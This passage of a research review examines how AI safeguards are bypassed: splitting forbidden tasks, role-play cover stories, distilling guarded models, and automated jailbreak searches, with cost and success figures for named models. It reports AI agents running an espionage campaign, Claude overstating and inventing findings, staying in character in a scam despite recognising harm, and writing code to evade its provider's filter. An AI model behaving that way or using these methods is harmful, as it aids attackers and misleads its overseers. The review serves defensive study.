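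The forbidden tasks were eight requests concerning chemical weapons. Kaunismaa and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed and trained it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 questions about harmless chemistry. They compared its answers to the forbidden requests with those of a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a measure called *performance gap recovered*:

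performance gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (strong model's score − score before)

If the open-weight model scored 1 before training and 1.8 afterwards, and the strong model scored 3, the open-weight model would have recovered 0.8 of the 2-point gap, or 40%. The actual average was 39%. A much smaller Llama model recovered 25%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the models' own answers produced small or negative gains, so the improvement depended on the strong model's answers. It also depended on the subject. In a separate comparison, training on harmless questions from the closest branch of chemistry recovered 34% of the gap, compared with 17% for biology and 7% to 11% for a more distant branch of chemistry. The subject should have mattered less if the open-weight model had only been imitating Claude's style.

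The 39% is a share of a difference in graded quality, not the share of the resulting instructions that would work. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each answer by comparing it with reference answers, part by part. Its preferences matched those of human experts in 88% of 120 comparisons, while always preferring the longer answer would have matched 72%. When the researchers inserted realistic mistakes into good answers, the grader lowered the score for only 51% of the mistakes. In chemistry, one such mistake can ruin a procedure. An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught 11% of the mistakes and put the recovered gap at 62% instead of 39%, so a laxer grader can make the attack seem much more effective.

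Limiting an attacker to harmless answers reduced the gain by about a third. Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which an attacker could get only by defeating its safeguards. Training on these recovered 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for harmless answers collected in a similar way.

A stricter filter did not do much better. The researchers tried the attack on an experimental system with safety classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. The system blocked 99.9% of the original harmless chemistry questions, and even refused to name a chemical that is easy and safe to make. But it answered questions on everyday subjects that involve chemistry, and training on those answers recovered 49% of the gap, compared with 47% for answers from a similar model without the classifiers. To prevent this, the provider would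 have to block even more harmless chemistry, though honest chemists would already have found the system nearly useless.

### Better guarded models and better open-weight models

Whether uplift will grow depends on which model improves. If the guarded model improves and the attacker's model stays the same, the attacker gains more from the guarded model's answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues found this when they trained the same Llama model on harmless answers from newer models. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71% of the gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Harmless answers from the newer model were thus more useful to the attacker than harmful answers from the older one. The percentage would presumably be lower if measured against Claude 4 Opus, but an attacker only cares about what the open-weight model can do.

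*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* tested the same question by changing only the model that answered the neutral questions. The attacker's 14-billion-parameter model, which had no refusals, did all the splitting and assembling. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models could make the assembled result more useful, according to a panel of four other models. Refusals interfered with this pattern. A DeepSeek model that refused 11% of the neutral questions outright did comparatively badly. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% but remained competitive, since a partial refusal can still contain something useful. The panel compared results in pairs, which shows which was better but not by how much. The comparisons did not include the attacker's model working alone.

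The paper also offers a theorem. Imagine an ideal model that answers permitted questions exactly as the training data would lead one to expect. If an attacker asks *k* questions, then:

difference in risk between the real and ideal models ≤ √(k × Δ / 2)

Here risk is the probability that the assembled answers form something forbidden, and Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's. As models improve, Δ shrinks, so the real risk must approach the ideal model's risk, whether that is high or low. The theorem doesn't show that better models are always more dangerous. The bound is also very loose. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with five questions the bound is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.4. If the model is off by 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a Δ of 5.

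A newer model isn't necessarily more useful to an attacker. In DecompBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and more often refused at least one subtask. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and attributed the failures to overthinking. They ran the two larger models only once each, so the result could change with another run or slightly different prompts.

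A stronger attacker model can make more use of the answers, as Gemma 4 31B did compared with Gemma 4 12B, but it also needs them less. Brown and colleagues repeated their test with much stronger open-weight models as the attacker. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B answered 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, but gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5, which refused less. Two other models gained more than 30 points from Gemini, but their scores alone were low partly because they refused some questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals. An attacker who had Qwen3-235B would have done better on this test by using it alone than by combining Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5, a pairing that scored 51%.

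However, the test was bound to show little uplift for the best open-weight models. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, agreed. This removed any question that only a closed model could answer. Zero uplift on this test doesn't rule out uplift on harder tasks, where the closed models still lead.

For any one task, then, uplift should rise as guarded models learn to do it and fall once open-weight models can do it too. Brown and colleagues say that open-weight models have historically trailed closed ones by at least six months, and that the gap is closing. If the gap stays about that size, splitting a task could give attackers a new capability some months before open-weight models offer it, and this would recur as frontier models learn new tasks. How much harm that does depends on what attackers can do in those months.

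The two trends are also connected, because the open-weight model in the experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues improved by learning from a guarded one. Anyone who trains an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers, even for an honest purpose, may therefore also help it catch up on forbidden tasks, and attackers who later download it won't need to ask the guarded model anything.

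## Do real attackers work this way?

In these experiments, the researchers decided how to attack. Real attackers can use whatever is easiest, whether that is splitting a task, jailbreaking the model, switching to a less guarded one, or asking for help that no safeguard blocks. Most of the public evidence about what they choose comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned.

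### An espionage campaign run by AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

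The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After a human operator chose a target, the system divided the attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The system tracked the attack and used the results to choose the next jobs.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Humans also decided whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

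Kothamasu and colleagues cite the campaign as a real decomposition attack, but it was also a jailbreak. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Security testers routinely break into networks with the owner's permission, which would otherwise be a crime. Splitting the task could hide the overall plan, but the operators still needed to explain why an agent should try someone else's password.

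It is also unclear how much splitting the tasks hid. Claude kept the context of the operation across several days and recorded the stolen credentials and the progress of the attack, so some of the agents probably had much more information than one innocent fragment. Anthropic doesn't report whether the cover story or the splitting would have worked alone.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. The group relied mostly on free, widely available security tools, so it gained mainly speed and labour from Claude.

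### Malware and weapons software in pieces

The clearest evidence that splitting a task can get past a deployed safeguard comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iranian user with multiple free accounts wanted spying software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The user also broke projects into ordinary-looking web development requests and spread the work over later, smaller sessions, where the safeguards "performed less consistently". The finished software could record keystrokes and take screenshots.

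Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Anthropic saw the user build and test the tools, but not use them on victims.

The same report describes four weapons projects whose developers split their work across many sessions to conceal what they were making. In the most detailed case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and made sure no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

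The developers in all four projects already had expertise and access to hardware. This fits the earlier argument that splitting a hard task mostly helps people who know how to put the pieces together. Bans may also come too late to stop such people. By the time Anthropic closed the Yemeni group's accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a similar malware case. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator mostly asked for component code that also has legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the operator "likely assembled" the pieces elsewhere. It found no evidence that the operator got anything that public sources didn't already offer. If OpenAI is right, splitting the task got around the refusals but did little for the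 operator beyond saving time. However, OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and couldn't see what happened outside its own service.

Attackers don't always split a task to hide something. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking hackers whose lead agent divided up reconnaissance so that many other agents could work on it at once. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that each worked on one kind of job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. The team might have done this to avoid detection or just to share out the work. Honest programmers divide up projects in the same ways, so it's hard to judge a user's intentions from the pattern alone.

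### Ordinary questions before a crime

In January 2025, someone detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. Brown and colleagues use the case as their main real-world example of decomposition. They quote press reports that the bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

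These questions don't establish that a decomposition attack took place, although they resemble one. Nothing in the quoted reports indicates that the combined answers provided something ChatGPT would have withheld, or that the bomber chose the questions to avoid a refusal. People planning a crime need a lot of ordinary information, and they may simply ask for it. The queries are also weak evidence of uplift, since anyone could find Arizona's fireworks law with a search engine.

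Brown and colleagues' other example is job fraud, one of the schemes in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). People seeking remote jobs under false identities used language models throughout the application process, for example to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. The case fits a broad definition of decomposition, because the overall scheme was prohibited even though each request was permitted. But Anna learned a secret by combining two harmless answers, whereas combining a cover letter with interview answers produces only a job application. The applicant supplied the false identity that made the application fraudulent, and an honest applicant could have sent the same requests.

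Anthropic's 2026 report describes a dating scam that split its work among several companies' models. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that all the profiles were human, though most were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. Other companies' models handled the pictures and gave suggested replies to the real people the studio had hired, so each provider had only part of the evidence. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

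### Propaganda and refused requests

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they hired local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for, and who, rather than AI, produced much of the centre's published material. Like Asimov's robots, each researcher did a harmless-looking part of a plan that somebody else understood.

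The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles. OpenAI found that false stories reached more people through established media than through fake social media accounts.

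Much of this work doesn't require bypassing a safeguard, because a chatbot will write an article or a progress report for almost anyone. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts involved in influence operations that used ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and format data for spreadsheets.

When a model refuses, some users reword the request. Anthropic reports that the builders of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording with Claude and kept working towards the same capability. A user linked to a Chinese police academy kept prompting after a refusal until Claude named ten private citizens to target for "control". These simple jailbreaks require much less planning than a decomposition attack.

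Other users do the refused part of the job without the model. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

### Changing the model or the account

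In biology, where filters are strictest, Anthropic's best-documented cases involve people who switched to another model. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. The request came from an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

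Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions straight to more permissive models, and its developers wrote an automatic test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu worked for weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judges that most of the help was clerical, and it doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The case suggests that a filter can reduce how much a model adds to a user's abilities, even when the user finds a way to continue.

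An attacker refused by a well-guarded model may save time by jailbreaking a less guarded one instead of splitting up the task. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

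Some attackers use stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. A stolen key makes the attacker's activity appear to come from the owner, but it doesn't make the model any more compliant. One French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political organisations for a month, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Another attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

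Stolen keys also supply a market in resold access. One reseller secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole their Claude credentials and sold those to other resellers.

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested training a model on a guarded model's answers in the laboratory, but this also happens outside it on a very large scale. Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect training data for its Qwen models, in 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The purpose was to build a better general model, not to extract forbidden knowledge, and the claim comes from a competitor. But Anthropic's research found that such training can pass on dangerous capabilities, and the original model's safeguards don't transfer.

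### How often attackers split tasks

Leaving aside these copying campaigns, Anthropic's 2026 report describes about three dozen operations. It explicitly attributes deliberate task-splitting to five: the Iranian malware project and the four weapons projects. The 2025 espionage campaign is a sixth case. In the Russian-language malware case, OpenAI saw requests for the pieces but inferred that they were assembled. Brown and colleagues inferred decomposition from ordinary requests in the Las Vegas bombing and job fraud cases. Their statement that such attacks are "common in practice" goes further than this evidence.

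Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so five in three dozen can't be treated as a rate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had sought help with developing malware, but only 6.5% with moving through a network after breaking in. The study classifies what attackers asked for, not how they got past the safeguards, so it doesn't show how many split their tasks. It also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out anyone who asked a few innocent-looking questions on each of several accounts.

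All these figures depend on what providers catch. Suppose 100 attackers use jailbreaks and another 100 split their tasks, and a provider catches half of the first group but only 5% of the second. Its records would contain 50 jailbreaks and five split tasks, so splitting would appear to account for 9% of attacks when the true share was half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we can't tell from the low count whether splitting is rare or common.

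The same bias affects what we can infer from the reports about attackers' preferences. Many of the banned users were careless. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic's systems and then named their institutions in conversation, and a Bangladeshi operator called a program "fake_news_3.py". The simpler routes of rewording a request, changing models and asking for unblocked help appear most often in the record, but careful attackers may be missing from it.

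Threat reports are also weak evidence about uplift, since a banned account shows only that someone wanted help. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers new offensive capabilities. Anthropic emphasises that individuals now run operations that used to take a team. Both may be right, because an attacker can gain speed and scale without learning to do anything new. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study. But their score measures how concerning the misuse is, not whether an attack would succeed, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

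In the Russian-language malware case, ChatGPT refused the operator's direct requests, so the operator asked for harmless-looking pieces instead. The Iranian user also got further with fragments than with open requests. If attackers split tasks mainly when simpler methods fail, splitting should become more common as refusals and filters improve, unless another model will do the whole task.

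## How have the safeguards of deployed models held up?

In 2023, a single jailbreak could get the whole answer from nearly every leading chatbot, so attackers had little reason to split up a task. The best-defended models have since become much harder to jailbreak, although skilled testers still manage it. Some competing models can be jailbroken by combining tricks that anyone can find online.

### Early jailbreaks, 2022 to 2024

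Users began jailbreaking ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, often by asking it to play a character who had no rules. OpenAI patched the prompts that spread, and users wrote new ones. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that combinations of such tricks got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to answer most of the harmful requests they tried. That summer, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program found strings of characters that jailbroke open-weight models, and the same strings often worked on commercial models. They succeeded on about half of the requests to GPT-4 and 66% of those to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% of those to Claude 2.

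Resistance to one kind of attack did not carry over to others. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted their attack to each model's weaknesses. With GPT-4 as the judge, they got harmful answers to all 50 test requests from GPT-4o and every Claude model they tried. At the time, commercial models relied mostly on refusal training, so an attacker who got past it usually faced no other safeguard. The test results are poor evidence of how much the answers would help an attacker, though, because many of the requests were for things anyone could look up.

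### Constitutional classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic introduced a second safeguard for requests that get past the model's own refusals, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is permitted in some subject, such as recipes for mustard, and what is forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two safety classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, Anthropic can add examples of it and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

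Anthropic first asked outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To win up to $15,000, they had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests, and needed so much computing power, that Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

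A second version of the classifiers was more practical. In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% worked on the unguarded model and 4.4% on the guarded one. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computing. In February 2025 Anthropic put this version online for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight forbidden questions on chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

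Participants spent 3,700 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak. Most of those hours were spent by people who did not find one, and the person who did needed a week at most. An attacker with that person's skill would need much less time than the average of 3,700 hours per jailbreak suggests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, to catch coded answers like the one Anna asked for. This takes more computing per check, so a small probe on the model's activations first picks out suspicious exchanges for the larger classifier. The combined system uses about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange, and adds around 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

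The successor blocks 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 5,000 false positives, compared with 38,000 at the earlier 0.38%. Most people never ask about chemistry or biology, so those who work in these fields presumably see far more blocks than average. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

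### Attackers who adapt

The 4.4% figure measures how the classifiers handle prompts that already existed when the test began. A real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt can get through by trying many times. If a filter catches 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. If that one turns out to be a universal jailbreak, the attacker can keep using it despite the filter's 99% catch rate.

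In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks fitted to each one, using several kinds of automated search as well as human testers. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence included.

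The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, further safety training and separate filters. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for a user.

These results cast doubt on how researchers had been testing defences. They are weaker evidence about commercial products, which have to be attacked directly to find out how well they hold up. The attackers knew how each defence worked, could try as often as they liked and ran no risk of losing an account. Most of the defences were also single additions to a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use several layers.

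### The UK institute's tests

Since late 2023, a British government team has tested the safeguards of AI models by posing as attackers, usually in cooperation with the company whose model it is testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised the team's first two years in December 2025. The team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

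The time needed to break the safeguards had grown, however. The UK AI Security Institute compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that its experts tested with requests about biological misuse. They broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took an expert more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

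That is real progress, but a 40-fold increase from a very low starting point can still leave a low cost. If the expert's time cost a hypothetical $150 an hour, the total would have risen from $25 to a little over $1,000, a trivial difference for a state programme. The comparison also covers only two systems, in the area of misuse that companies defend most heavily. But the testers presumably got better with practice, so the times may understate how much the safeguards improved.

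Safeguards outside biology had improved much less. The same model could take many hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and far less time for other subjects, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Safeguards also differed widely between companies. Basic, easily found jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

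In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack on constitutional classifiers. For about $330, the attack raised the average score on unseen questions about biological misuse from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with some simple extra prompting. A similar attack on the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 75.6% for about $210. The scores reflect how many of the expected technical details the answers contained.

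Those prices leave out most of what the attack required. The UK AI Security Institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. Each run also took well over half a million queries, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who set off the classifiers that often would probably be banned early on. The attack therefore shows that the classifiers can fail against a determined search, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could finish one.

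### The same attacks on four models

The Institute doesn't name the systems it compares, and its experts attack each one differently. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted a public comparison that used the same attacks on every model. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published the first results for four leading models.

They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some of these carry the harmful request, and others change how it looks or add pressure to comply. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

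The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. There were 72 requests in each. Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages, separately for each model and area:

1. Each jailbreak faced eight requests and went on if it worked on at least four.
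2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to work on at least 12.
3. The rest faced all 72 and had to work on at least 54, which is 75%.

A jailbreak that passed the third stage in at least one area counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-built ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
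| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for Grok 4.5, and nearly half were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored them to either model. Grok's safeguards had improved in biology, where ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

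Timm and colleagues based the $14,200 figure on a random sample of 1,000 combinations, in which they found no universal ones for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If three in every 1,000 combinations were universal, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. An attacker drawing combinations at random should therefore expect to test at least 330 or so to find a universal one, and $14,200 is their estimate of what that would cost.

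The dollar figures in the table come from two methods. Those for Grok and Gemini are averages, the money spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $14,200 comes from a more careful model of an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and gets no credit for near-duplicates. By that second method, finding a universal jailbreak for a single area, excluding biology, would cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. The gap between the weak and strong models is large by either method, and by the second it is at least 24-fold to 140-fold.

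FAR.AI overstated the result for Grok in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, although Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks, its weakest area, while the more careful method gives $206.

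### What the zeros mean

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This fits the UK institute's finding that companies defend biology best, but the grading may also have contributed. A small OpenAI model graded the answers. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including 20 of 60 in biology. If it missed a third of successes evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed. The misses can't be quite that even, since ten jailbreaks reached 75% for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the test probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, most of all in biology.

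The human graders read 100 random answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks, so undercounting doesn't explain the results for the Claude and GPT models. The difference between the two pairs of companies is also much too large to be a grading error.

A bigger gap in the test is that Timm and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests each model refuses, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score. In the week they tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety margin still covered nearly all of biology, so some of the model's strength in that area came from refusing biologists' harmless requests.

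The test also leaves out attacks that adapt to their target. All 1,500 jailbreaks were fixed in advance, and although some included a follow-up message, its wording did not depend on the model's reply. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such methods can work where fixed attacks stop working, so they call their test a minimum standard. Failing it is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are poor, but passing it means only that an attacker will need a better method than trying known jailbreaks in random order.

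Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. But according to The Decoder, the UK institute had already found one for cyberattacks after six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version held because of a problem with how OpenAI had configured it. So either the update worked or FAR.AI's predetermined attacks were too weak to find any remaining jailbreaks.

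The record for GPT-5.6 Sol is similar. OpenAI's system card, published shortly before FAR.AI tested the model, says that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked over long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, looking for software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks and fixed them before launch, but the UK institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

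Unlike a criminal, the Institute's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone without this information would need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer. If the extra time is a few days, an expert could still find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200. That figure is a lower bound on the cost of random search with FAR.AI's tools, not an estimate of *c*, the cost of the easiest way around the safeguards.

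OpenAI's own testing suggests that a jailbreak can leave a capable model's abilities almost intact. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a test that involves real software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This jailbreak therefore differs from older ones that made models' answers much worse. With the safeguards on, it at first let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero for that attack.

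In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models. Their latest example was a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This may be one of the Institute's findings or a newer one. Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write the leaderboard report, so the leaderboard's own makers don't treat its zeros as proof that the models are secure. The best-known case for Claude Fable 5 is an alleged narrower jailbreak, which led the US government to cut off access to the model within days of its launch.

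Probably only some jailbreaks become public. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to publish anything without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that when Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, the only response was an automated reply. If no jailbreaks have been published for a model, it may therefore be hard to break, or the people who broke it may not be allowed to say so.

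### GPT-6 Astra

FAR.AI's first results predate the models of autumn 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model was much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training methods but gives no rates. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its own cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refuses 59%. The share of requests that get past the model's refusals therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

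These rates cover only the model's refusals. An attacker also has to get past the classifiers, so the whole system should do better. But OpenAI measured the rates on its own collection of jailbreaks, and it also checks that Astra resists the ones testers found in earlier models. Nasr and colleagues warned about this kind of test. The results are good evidence that old jailbreaks have stopped working, but they don't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. To compare Astra with Sol, we would need to know how many hours the UK institute takes to break Astra under the same conditions.

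### Why some systems hold up better

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Greater capability can even help an attacker who uses a code that the filter can't read.

The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this. Anthropic began using constitutional classifiers in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI deployed its layered safeguards that July. By the time of FAR.AI's tests, both companies had spent about a year breaking and repairing these systems. The four models are of the same generation, so the limits of current technology don't explain why two of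 them had weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues note that every defence they recommend, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and activations, is already used and publicly described by other companies.

This comparison covers only a few companies, which differ in many ways, and outsiders can't see what each one spends on safeguards. Anthropic's test of its first classifiers is better evidence that the extra layers make the difference, because it used the same model and the same jailbreak prompts with and without the classifiers. Adding the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

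The other companies could have found their models' weak points without hiring an expert, by running a cheap automated search before release. The random jailbreaks did best on Grok and Gemini in almost exactly the same areas as the expert's, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two. The companies could then have trained their filters on whatever the search found.

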